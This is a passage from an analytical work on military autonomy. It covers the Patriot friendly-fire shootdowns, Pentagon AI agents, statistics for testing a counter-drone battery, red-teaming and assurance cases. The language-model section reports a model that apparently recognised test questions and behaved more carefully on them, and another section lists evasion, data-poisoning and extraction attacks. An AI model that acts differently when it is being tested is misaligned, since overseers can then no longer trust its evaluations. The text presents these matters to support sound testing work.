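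The British board of inquiry found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broad, covering types from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

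On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 thought an enemy radar was targeting him and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot system, and the missile damaged it but hurt nobody.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre, Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, so that they could not fire immediately. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers became available, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18.

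The Tornado's crew died because the people who made the final decision to fire had a wrong classification, little other information and about a minute. The F/A-18's pilot died because an order meant to prepare the launchers also removed the last barrier to automatic fire. A rule requiring human consent would have addressed only the second accident. The battery's "ready" control should therefore not fire the gun in any mode, and the console should show what will happen if the operator does nothing.

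A Pentagon advisory task force reported in 2005 that identification had performed poorly, that Patriot units lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that the system was too automatic for the conditions. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot batteries millions of chances to make a mistake. Two shootdowns are about one per 20,000 sorties, far below the battery's limit of one wrong engagement per 1,000 friendly passes, although a sortie and a pass are not the same thing.

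John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, blamed developers for automating functions without thinking enough about the effect on operators, and the Army for trusting the automation too readily. His explanation and the board's findings support each other, because crews who train on routine drills are unlikely to question a classification in combat, especially if the console shows nothing they can check it against.

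### When levels become permissions

The Pentagon is now also applying autonomy to the steps before a weapon is fired. It revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

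This describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. However, when people go from initiating actions to monitoring them, the system moves roughly from level 5 to level 6, and the battery example shows how few decisions someone monitoring may have time to examine.

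On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will recommend courses of action, that people will continue to supervise, and that predictive targeting will be one of the first uses.

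On the 1978 scale, recommending a course of action is only level 3 or 4. Under the 2000 model, though, the network counts as highly automated in gathering and analysing information, and it influences the choice by filtering which options a commander sees. If the right option is to wait and the agents do not list it, the commander may not think of it in the few seconds the network has saved.

An agent's levels of autonomy are mainly permissions to use tools. The airfield's language model might read radar logs freely, draft a flight notice for approval, send a routine weather update without approval, and have no connection to the gun. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* suggests using transfer-of-control methods to decide when an agent should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or hand back control. These decisions would depend on whether the agent can undo the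 action, how uncertain the tool's result is and whether a person is available. Users could also limit the agent's tools, resources and tasks without specifying every action.

These permissions can combine in ways nobody intended. An agent that can edit the flight schedule but cannot fire the gun could still delete a transport's arrival. If that transport is then mislabelled "drone", the operator has one less reason to doubt the label. Permission to edit the schedule should therefore be harder to obtain than permission to read it.

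The number of agents is also a problem. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that Pentagon staff were enthusiastic about building their own agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. This is one person's view, but the problem resembles the operator's difficulty with the fourth drone. If every agent can ask a person for authorisation, the requests will eventually arrive faster than people can read them. Staff may then approve requests without reading them, or give the agents standing permission.

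### Whether levels only go up

The most serious objection to graduated autonomy is that commanders will only ever raise the level. Each extra drone strengthens the case for veto or independent mode, and attackers will not give the operator more time to think. The Pentagon's leaders are also emphasising speed. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

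A system's level of autonomy can be lowered, as the Patriot case shows. Units put their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, and the task force later recommended more control by operators. But these changes followed deaths, and putting launchers on standby was an improvised measure that did not prevent the next accident. Armed forces may also use a weapon with less autonomy than it is technically capable of, as with the Altius, though its operators may never have faced an attack too large to handle one target at a time.

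The objection is therefore largely right about what happens during an attack. Lowering the level of autonomy usually requires a quieter moment or someone who is not under fire. If an approval expires after two hours, the commander has to decide again, and a log of every increase would let his superiors see whether an emergency setting had become routine.

He can also raise the level for only some tracks. The battery might fire automatically at tracks that are outside the corridor, send no transponder reply, match no scheduled flight and arrive in a group of four or more, but need his consent to fire at any others. He could then use his three consents on the doubtful tracks. A damaged transport with a dead transponder could meet all four conditions if it flew among the drones, so the squadron would need to test that case before anyone turned the mode on.

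## How much testing is enough before fielding

The squadron could test that case by unloading the gun and flying a transport past the battery among a group of drones, with the transport's transponder off. If the battery requested consent, that would show only that it had done so once. The battery's limit is 1 wrong engagement in 1,000 friendly passes, and showing that it meets this limit takes thousands of passes. Testers can use fewer, but every method of doing so relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

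### From data checks to an acting enemy

Testers usually start with cheap tests that cover many situations and finish with expensive ones that come close to combat. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, methods that examine huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, while the most accurate tests are too slow and costly to cover many. After each stage, testers can drop conditions in which the system easily succeeds or is certain to fail, because more tests there would teach them little.

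Data checks come first. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) separates data verification from validation. Verification checks whether the labels are right, whether there are enough examples and whether anyone has tampered with the data, while validation checks whether the data suit the mission. A set of 50,000 correctly labelled tracks would be unsuitable for the battery if none showed a helicopter at night. Artificial images need an extra check, because a network trained on them will work in the real world only if they share the relevant patterns with real images.

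Component tests then measure the network alone. Like Britain's rules, the Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires separate data for an independent check. The developers must never see these data, which should include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Testers must also choose the right score. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. In another example, a contract rewards the maker of a chemical-agent detector only for catching attacks, so the detector raises too many false alarms to be usable. The battery's testers should therefore find out what its developers were paid to maximise.

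In simulation, the tracking, labelling and firing software is tested together in a virtual sky. The simulation can run faster than real time and, according to the Department of Defense, cover trillions of scenarios. Testers then run the software in real time on the computer it will use in the field, mainly to check its timing, because a correct order to stop firing is useless if it arrives a second late. The operational-test manual also tells testers to consider whether compressing or converting a network for different hardware has changed its behaviour. Operators can take part at this stage, using simulated consoles.

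Range trials use the real battery on a closed site where the testers control what flies past. Testers can mix real aircraft with simulated drones, which lets them stage an attack by 30 drones without launching that many. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the battery in a realistic exercise against people playing the enemy. The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The vendor's engineers would be poor substitutes for the crew because they already know the battery's weaknesses.

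This sequence works best when testers can measure a system at selected points and estimate its behaviour in between. Aircraft testers can do that, and they know performance changes abruptly near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out that no comparable theory predicts where a network's behaviour will change. Failures can be scattered among ordinary conditions rather than at the extremes, and a tiny change in the input can cause one. The Department therefore considers comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components and recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately.

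### Counting clean passes

Let *p* be the chance that the battery wrongly engages a friendly aircraft on any one pass. The chance of a clean pass is then 1 − p. If the passes are independent, the chance of *n* clean passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dangerous battery could get through a short test by luck, so the testers make the test long enough for this to be unlikely. If they want confidence *C*, a battery exactly at the limit should have a chance of no more than 1 − C of a clean run:

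(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of passes:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 passes without an error (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, rounded up). With 40 friendly aircraft passing a day, the test would take 75 days. At this confidence level, the number of passes is roughly 3 divided by *p*, where *p* is the error-rate limit.

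If the testers allow one error, they have to add the chance of exactly one error, n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. The total falls to 5% at about 4,740 passes.

The longer test is less likely to fail a good battery. Suppose the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required. The battery would still have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 passes and failing the zero-error test, but only about an 8% chance of making two or more in 4,740 passes and failing the longer one.

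Testers have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan for 2,995 clean passes, see one error and then extend the test to 4,740, a battery exactly at the limit gets a second chance and would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A program manager under pressure to deliver may be tempted to extend the test anyway.

The passes must also resemble real use. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one approach in a hundred is in fog. A test of 2,995 ordinary passes would include about 30 in fog, and 30 passes without an error would rule out only error rates above roughly 1 in 10. If testers relied on natural traffic, they would need about 300,000 passes to show that the battery met the 1-in-1,000 limit in fog, which would take 20 years.

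The formula also assumes that the passes are independent. If errors depend mainly on the weather, testers may learn little more from 40 passes on one clear day than from a single pass. Passes spread over a winter and a summer are much better evidence than the same number in two sunny weeks, although the formula gives the same result for both.

### Counting the operator as part of the system

In consent mode, a wrong proposal becomes a wrong shot only if the operator agrees to it. Let *q* be the rate of wrong proposals per friendly pass and *c* the share of them that the operator catches. Then

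wrong shots per pass = q × (1 − c)

The better the operator, the more errors the machine may make within the same overall limit, and the fewer passes the testers need:

| Wrong proposals the operator catches | Permitted rate of wrong proposals | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 20% | 1 in 800 | about 2,400 |
| 80% | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 299 |

The machine test takes 15 days instead of 75 if the operator catches 80% of the machine's errors. But if the squadron assumes 80% and the operator catches only 20%, a machine that errs once in 200 passes will cause four wrong shots in every 1,000 passes, or one every six days.

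Testers therefore have to measure the catch rate with the planted-error trial described earlier. The same formula applies, with missed errors in place of wrong engagements. To show at 95% confidence that operators catch at least 80% of errors, the testers need 14 planted errors with no misses. To show 90%, they need 29 with no misses. Good operators would again often fail these small trials, since those who truly catch 90% would catch all 14 only 23% of the time. If the testers instead plant 100 errors and allow up to 13 misses, the same operators would pass the 80% standard 88% of the time. If one track in 50 carries a planted error and each decision takes 10 seconds, that larger trial requires 5,000 tracks and about 14 hours of decisions, which the testers should spread over many crews.

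Requiring a pass on both tests limits the risk of approving a bad combination to at most 5%. If the battery and its crew together exceed the limit, either the machine errs more often than 1 in 200 or the operators catch fewer than 80% of its errors, and the corresponding test has at most a 5% chance of missing that. This reasoning fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the network's real ones. Fog could cause the network to err and also hide the aircraft from the operator, so a catch rate measured on clear images would be too high.

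Testers need a separate catch rate for each mode. In the attack described earlier, with three drones and one mislabelled friendly aircraft, operators in veto mode prevented the wrong shot only 22.5% of the time. A squadron that plans to use veto mode in such attacks should therefore expect to need over 2,300 clean passes, even if its operators do very well in consent mode. The testers could avoid estimating a catch rate by running all 2,995 passes with a crew at the console and counting only the shots that would have been fired. That would take longer, and the crew would have to act throughout as if the gun were loaded.

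### Getting by with fewer passes

Designed experiments save passes by choosing test conditions deliberately. Suppose the testers vary visibility (three settings), aircraft type (four), direction of approach (four), time of day (two), number of tracks (three) and jamming (two). There are 576 combinations, but 16 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings at least once. This is a form of what the operational-test manual calls combinatorial testing. It is good at finding errors caused by two conditions together, such as errors on helicopters at night. It can miss an error that occurs only with a helicopter, at night and under jamming, and 16 runs cannot show that any error is as rare as 1 in 1,000.

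The Department of Defense also warns that the statistics normally used with designed experiments tend to make neural networks look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour. These methods depend on a system behaving smoothly between the tested points, which a neural network may not do.

Testers can also fly more passes in difficult conditions than would occur naturally, then correct for the difference. If half of 1,000 test passes take place in fog and the battery makes five errors, all in fog, the raw error rate is 5 in 1,000. The rate in fog is 1 in 100, and since only one real approach in a hundred is in fog, the estimated rate in ordinary use is 1 in 10,000. That estimate is uncertain because 500 error-free passes in clear weather only rule out an error rate above about 1 in 170 there. The test therefore provides much better evidence about the battery's performance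 in fog than about whether it meets its overall limit.

Scenario coverage replaces the count of passes with a list of situations that matter, such as a damaged transport, two helicopters in formation or a flight that arrives an hour early. The operational-test manual suggests two related measures of a test set's adequacy: how much it differs from the training data, and how closely its combinations of features match those in the real environment. Coverage keeps testers from flying the same easy approach 3,000 times. But the list can include only situations that testers think of, and handling each of 200 situations correctly once does not show that a battery has a low error rate in any of them.

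Another option is to search a simulation for failures. A program runs one scenario, measures how close the battery came to an error, and changes the conditions to bring it closer. After a few thousand runs, it might find that the network mislabels a transport plane that is banking with the low sun behind it. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of step-by-step search because failures can lie between the points of an ordinary test plan. Engineers can use a failure to decide what to fix or exclude from the envelope, but they can't tell from it how often the failure would happen. A poor search may also find nothing even when failures exist.

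Prior evidence can also count towards the total. Suppose the previous version of the network completed 2,000 clean passes and the testers decide that each is worth half a pass by the new version. They then need 1,995 new passes instead of 2,995. This discount is a judgment, and if retraining has changed the network so much that the old passes are worth nothing, the testers can conclude from 1,995 clean passes only that the error rate is below about 1 in 670. They should agree on the discount before they see the new results, and somebody who doesn't gain from early delivery should set it.

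### How far to trust the simulator

Testers can run as many simulated passes as they want, but the results are useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles the airfield. The Department of Defense calls the difference between simulated and real behaviour the "reality gap". Its causes include real-world uncertainties and interactions that the simulator leaves out. Simulation platforms can also differ in how they calculate rotation, which makes them harder to link to live equipment. Software built to run in real time may behave unrealistically when testers speed it up. The Department advises against treating simulation as a replacement for live tests. It also recommends government-owned simulators, so that the results don't depend on the developer's goals.

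The reality gap depends on the simulator, the sensors and the network, so a general figure would be of little use to the squadron, and the testers have to measure their own. They could fly 200 real passes, recreate each one in the simulator with the same aircraft, path, light and weather, and compare the network's labels for each real pass with those for its simulated version.

Comparing only the averages would be a mistake, because a simulator can match the real error rate while producing different errors. Suppose the network mislabels four of the 200 real passes and four of the simulated ones, but only one pass is in both groups. The error rates are identical, but the simulator missed three of the real errors and produced three false ones. Engineers who used it to find weaknesses would spend much of their time on problems that don't exist. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends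 comparing the spread of results as well as the mean, which is better but could still miss this mismatch.

Even 200 matched passes reveal only common differences. Suppose ice forms on the camera housing in one pass in a hundred, and the network mislabels a fifth of friendly aircraft when ice is present. That alone would cause two errors in 1,000 passes, twice the limit. If nobody has modelled the ice, even a million simulated passes would not reveal the problem. Simulation is therefore better for finding errors and comparing versions than for proving the final error rate.

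The airfield's own traffic can supply real passes at almost no cost. The battery can track and label every arriving aircraft with the gun disconnected, while the testers record what it would have done. This tests the battery with real weather, pilots and sensor faults. The traffic won't supply many enemy drones, so the testers still need the range for those. The crew may also relax when they know the gun can't fire.

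### People who try to fool it

An error rate measured on ordinary traffic does not predict how the battery will perform against an enemy, because the enemy does not choose his drones at random. If he finds one disguise that makes the network label a drone as friendly, he can use it on every drone. In red-teaming, skilled testers play the attacker and try to find such weaknesses first.

The Department of Defense manual requires survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include several kinds of attack. Evasion means deceiving a system while it is in use, for example with an object that looks or moves like something else. Data poisoning means tampering with the system's training or test data. Interrogation means querying a system to learn about it, and extraction means getting information out of it. Testers have to consider attacks on the sensors and data as well as on the network.

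A red team can report how much access, time and equipment it needed, though it can't produce an error rate. A deception that took two people an afternoon with a borrowed drone is far more worrying than one that took a laboratory six months with a copy of the network's weights. The team should also try its deceptions on the crew, because a disguise that fools the network but looks absurd on camera is a serious threat in independent mode and a smaller one in consent mode. If the red team finds nothing, that is good evidence of security only against attackers with similar skill and access, as it was when hackers failed to break into DARPA's rebuilt quadcopter in six weeks.

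### A new version every month

Suppose engineers retrain the battery's network every 30 days, and 1,200 friendly aircraft pass in that time. Even if the network makes no errors on them, testers can only rule out an error rate above 1 in 400 at 95% confidence before the next version replaces it. Live passes alone therefore can't show with that confidence that any version meets the 1-in-1,000 limit. The squadron has to retrain less often, rely on an operator with a proven rate of catching errors, or accept evidence from earlier versions.

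The Department of Defense says that with continuous retraining, testers no longer have a fixed configuration to test, so their conclusions have to apply beyond the version they tested. Part of the answer is to automate retesting. Testers can replay all the recorded tracks through each new version overnight, including every case that an earlier version got wrong.

They can also compare the old and new versions directly, which the operational-test manual calls differential testing. If the two networks disagree on 300 of 100,000 recorded tracks, experts need to examine only those 300 to find out what has changed. However, this misses any mistake that both versions make. The recordings also become weaker evidence over time, because developers who see the results each month will gradually fit the network to the recordings, even if they never see the tracks. Testers can slow this by continually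 enlarging the independent test set, as the manual instructs.

A new version that passes the replay may still not suit a crew used to the old one. A small update may justify a short trial with operators, and a new type of explanation on the screen may justify a full one. Fasano and Silva would check every update against their fixed prohibitions, which makes the corridor rule easier to retest but doesn't help with retesting the labels.

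Conditions can change after the software is fielded. The squadron may receive a new type of transport, or the enemy may acquire a quieter drone. The Department of Defense requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. For the battery, one trigger could be a rise in the share of tracks that its monitor flags as unfamiliar. Testers must also support timely detection of changes in the incoming data and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

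### Modes and the changes between them

A battery that works in each of its four modes can still fail when it switches between them. Each mode can change to any of the other three, so there are 12 possible changes. Each change can happen when nothing is being tracked, while a proposal is waiting for consent, during a veto countdown or in the middle of a burst. That gives 48 combinations, though some cannot occur.

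Suppose the battery is in veto mode with three seconds left before it fires, and the visibility sensor makes it step down to consent mode. The software should cancel the countdown and ask for consent. If it changes the mode on the screen but lets the countdown run, the gun will fire without consent while the console shows that consent is required. Testing each mode separately would never reveal this fault. The Patriot system's shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003 was the same general kind of failure.

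The software that changes the system's level of autonomy is ordinary code with a small number of states, so engineers can check every case or prove the rules correct. The crew's response is harder to test, because testers have to measure how long the crew takes to understand the situation after a sudden change, on both busy and quiet nights.

Adding a runtime monitor can make a design safer but lengthen the test programme, because the monitor and its backup also need testing. The Department of Defense wants testers to verify that the monitor recognises when the network is unreliable, that it switches to the backup and back again in time, and that the backup can do the job. Testers also have to check that the parts don't interact in harmful ways.

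The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Coons and Reed, would require tests of this kind. Its "operating states" are roughly the battery's modes. The Pentagon's chief of operational testing would direct additional tests for each new or revised state. Changes to the table of permitted transitions could require new operational tests of the whole system, which is sensible because one new transition can make an old mode reachable in circumstances that nobody tested.

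The bill has a large exemption, however, for operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to stop time-critical or saturation attacks. A battery that shoots down drones in veto mode would probably qualify, so the requirement to test its transitions would not apply. The Senate bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified. A retrained network may have entirely different weights from its predecessor despite having the same design, so officials would need to define similarity by tested behaviour.

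### Language models

All these methods are harder to apply to the airfield's language model because its task is open-ended. If it answers 2,995 past questions without a serious error, that supports a limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 answers, but only for similar questions. Staff will ask different ones once they discover what it can do.

The Department of Defense notes that people often use generative models for tasks that their developers never trained them to do. ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs from general descriptions somewhat surprised OpenAI. Testers may therefore have to find out which tasks a model does reliably, in addition to how well it does the intended one. The Department described testing of generative AI in 2025 as "still in its infancy".

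A model can also give different answers to the same question, so testers should ask each question more than once. To show that the model gets one question wrong less than 1% of the time, they need 299 correct answers, or 299,000 for a set of 1,000 questions. A computer can produce that many quickly, but people can't grade them all. A second model can do the grading, but the result then depends on which model grades, as it did in Young's experiment on planted hints.

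A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which would violate the zero-failure formula's assumption that it behaves the same in the test as in use. Suppose a model recognised 26% of 2,995 test questions, as Claude seemed to in the coding benchmark mentioned earlier, and was more careful on those. Only the other 2,216 or so would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and they would support an error rate of about 1 in 740, provided they were still representative. The testers may not know which questions the model recognised, and if it recognised nearly all of them, they would have almost no evidence of its normal behaviour.

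The best remedy is to make the test as much like ordinary work as possible. Testers can copy real messages, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, and slip them into the normal flow. They can also record the model's output during live use, before anyone relies on it, and compare its error rate with the test's. If the live rate is much higher, either the test questions were too easy or the model behaved differently on them, and the squadron should disregard the test score either way. A low error rate doesn't show how the model handles messages an enemy writes to mislead it, so the red team needs to try writing such messages as well.

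### Drone boats and other trials

The US Navy's 2025 drone-boat trials show the kind of failure that appears when separately built parts first work together. Reuters reported that during a July test off California, one autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

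According to a person with direct knowledge, both accidents resulted from software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that directed them. Each company could have tested its own part thoroughly without finding such a fault. The accidents also involved a stationary boat in the path of another and a boat under tow, which a list of normal missions could easily omit. A test of every mode would have to include being under tow and check that the engine cannot respond to commands in that mode.

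In April 2025 the Navy's procurement unit had publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats. One good demonstration is very weak evidence of reliability, as the two accidents suggest, though Reuters does not establish that the same software caused them. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the control software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents.

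A trial can be worthwhile even if it has accidents, because faults found off California do much less harm than faults found in a war. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) also reports setbacks with weapons technology from Anduril, the company behind the Altius drone. Readers cannot work out an error rate from a list of failures unless the number of attempts is also published.

Announcements of success have the same gap. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* relays the shipbuilder HII's announcement that it tested two small autonomous boats at sea in December 2025. The tests included company demonstrations, government-led assessments of autonomy and trials in degraded conditions. The Defense Innovation Unit concluded that the boats met the project's key technical goals, which supports a possible move to production. The announcement gives no failure rate.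 Even 100 missions without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 3%.

The AI pilot in the X-62A has a more informative published record, since Lockheed Martin reported 27 intercepts in April 2026. If all 27 succeeded and were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above about 11% at 95% confidence. Each flight included several intercepts in the same weather and against the same aircraft, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker. The record is impressive as a demonstration that the technique works, but it is far from what the battery would need.

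The Navy is meanwhile buying larger vessels. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) describes seven companies that began testing uncrewed systems at sea in the summer of 2026. On 29 September the Navy announced orders for 30 medium uncrewed vessels from three companies, at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). By late October one medium vessel was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Deployments can give the Navy far more hours at sea than trials do. If crews record those hours and every failure and manual takeover, the Navy can calculate how often each occurs per hour, which the announcements don't report.

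## The case for fielding and who approves it

By the end of testing, the squadron has a proof of the corridor code, a runtime monitor, trials of the crew and hundreds or thousands of recorded passes. None of these alone justifies connecting the gun. The proof does not protect a helicopter outside the corridor, and 598 clean passes are too few unless operators catch four in five of the battery's mistakes. An assurance case combines the evidence into one argument, so that an official who has never seen the battery can find the argument's weakest step before signing.

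### An assurance case for consent mode

The case starts from one claim about the whole system. Engineers break it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and list the questions the evidence leaves open. The main claim for the battery could be that in consent mode, at this airfield and inside the approved envelope, it fires at a friendly aircraft on fewer than 1 in 1,000 passes and stops an agreed share of attacking drones. The second requirement is needed because a gun that never fired would meet the first. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 similarly defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission.

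| Smaller claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The gun never fires into the approach corridor | Proof of the corridor code, tests of the monitor and backup | A misaligned bearing sensor or wrong coordinates |
| The gun never fires without consent | Check of every state in the mode-switching code, tests of every change of mode | The console could show the operator the wrong track |
| The battery proposes a friendly aircraft on fewer than 1 in 200 passes | 598 passes without a wrong proposal | Few passes in fog, and no enemy trying to fool the network |
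| Operators reject at least 80% of wrong proposals | 100 planted errors, of which the crews missed no more than 13 | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| The battery stops the agreed share of drones | Range trials with real and simulated drones | The enemy may bring a new type |
| The crew learns when conditions leave the envelope | Tests of the visibility sensor and the alarm for unfamiliar tracks | Some new aircraft look familiar to the network |

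Multiplying the limits for the network and the operators gives 1 wrong shot in 1,000 passes, but only if operators catch the network's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. If they caught only half of the real ones, perhaps because of fog, the rate would rise to 1 in 400. The case should include this assumption next to the calculation, and the squadron could exclude fog from the envelope until a trial has tested it.

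The corridor proof depends on neither the network nor the operator, so a mistake in the multiplication endangers only aircraft outside the corridor.

People can also write a long assurance case without thinking hard about it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The battery's squadron could reduce this risk by asking someone outside the programme to write down the most likely way for the gun to hit a friendly aircraft, then checking which row of the table would prevent it.

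Independent mode needs a different case, as does veto mode. In independent mode there is no operator, so the claim about rejected proposals disappears and the network alone has to meet the 1-in-1,000 limit, which takes 2,995 clean passes instead of 598. The claim about consent becomes a claim that the gun fires only while a commander's order is in force. Nobody is at the console to react to an alarm, so testers have to show that the battery holds fire by itself when conditions leave the envelope. The red team's results also matter more. Someone has to decide in advance where stray rounds may land, since nobody will weigh the village against the transport at the time.

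### York's method for the network

The claim about wrong proposals is the hardest to support because it rests on a neural network. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this part of the case in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each one produces both evidence and a piece of the written argument:

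1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and its hazards, and work out which safety requirement falls on the learned component. For the battery's network, this is the limit of 1 wrong proposal in 200 passes.
2. **Requirements.** They turn that limit into requirements for the network alone, such as a maximum error rate at each distance and visibility.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and show that the collected data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A shortage of medical helicopters should come to light here.
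4. **Learning.** They train the network, test it internally and justify their choices of design and settings.
5. **Verification.** They check the network against its requirements with data that its developers have not used.
6. **Deployment.** They install it in the real system, check that their earlier assumptions still hold, and plan how to catch and record its errors in use.

The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the network mislabels helicopters at dusk, the engineers might return to the data stage, collect more examples and retrain. They also have to revise the written argument, which makes it harder to patch the network while leaving the old justification in place.

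AMLAS suits a system that learned its rules from data, because it gives reviewers evidence to inspect for each choice people made in developing the system. It does not reduce the number of passes that testers need. It also takes the requirement for the whole system as given, so if 1 in 200 is the wrong limit, the battery will be unsafe even if every stage goes well. York has a companion method, SACE, for the complete system. AMLAS is a poor fit for the airfield's language model, because the first stage requires a defined role and the staff use the model for whatever they like.

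### Unlocking a mode as evidence grows

An official need not approve all four modes at once. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic and the legal scholar Mitt Regan propose staged fielding, in which a weapon enters service with little autonomy and gains more only as evidence accumulates. At the airfield, the stages might look like this:

| What the battery may do | What unlocks it |
|---|---|
| Track and label with the gun disconnected | Data checks, simulation and the corridor proof |
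| Fire in consent mode | 598 clean passes and the trial with planted errors |
| Fire in veto mode during mass attacks | Over 2,300 clean passes and a crew trial in veto mode |
| Fire in independent mode for two hours on a commander's order | 2,995 clean passes, a red-team trial and senior approval |

Fielding the system in consent mode is attractive because it produces evidence about independent mode. The network computes the same label in both modes, so any friendly aircraft it proposes as a target in consent mode is one it would have fired at in independent mode. At 40 passes a day, the squadron could collect the required 2,995 passes in 75 days while an operator guards against mistakes. This works only if the log includes the proposals that operators rejected, because counting only shots would leave out the network's errors that operators caught.

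The squadron should fix in advance how many attempts a battery gets at the 2,995 clean passes in a row that unlock independent mode. A battery with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which should fail, has about a 5% chance of completing any one attempt. If the squadron restarts the count after every error and sets no limit on attempts, that battery will eventually succeed, after about 19,000 passes on average, or 16 months.

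Retraining also restarts the count, so a commander who wants independent mode has to pause the monthly updates. The plan should include rules for reducing the battery's autonomy as well as increasing it, for instance by returning it to an earlier stage after a wrong shot or when the squadron receives a new type of aircraft.

### The Pentagon's two reviews

In the United States, the battery's modes determine who has to approve it. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts four kinds of weapon:

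- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks by materiel such as drones and missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include a drone jammer

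A battery with only command, consent and veto modes would probably need no senior review, because its veto mode defends a staffed base. If the maker adds an independent mode, the whole weapon needs both senior reviews, even if the squadron never plans to use that mode. Officials have to record their reasons for claiming an exemption before development and again before fielding. The exemption also depends on how a unit uses the weapon. A commander who wanted to run the battery in veto mode at an unstaffed depot would need specific approval first.

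The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Their main checks move from plans to results:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, training and tactics allow it |
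| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
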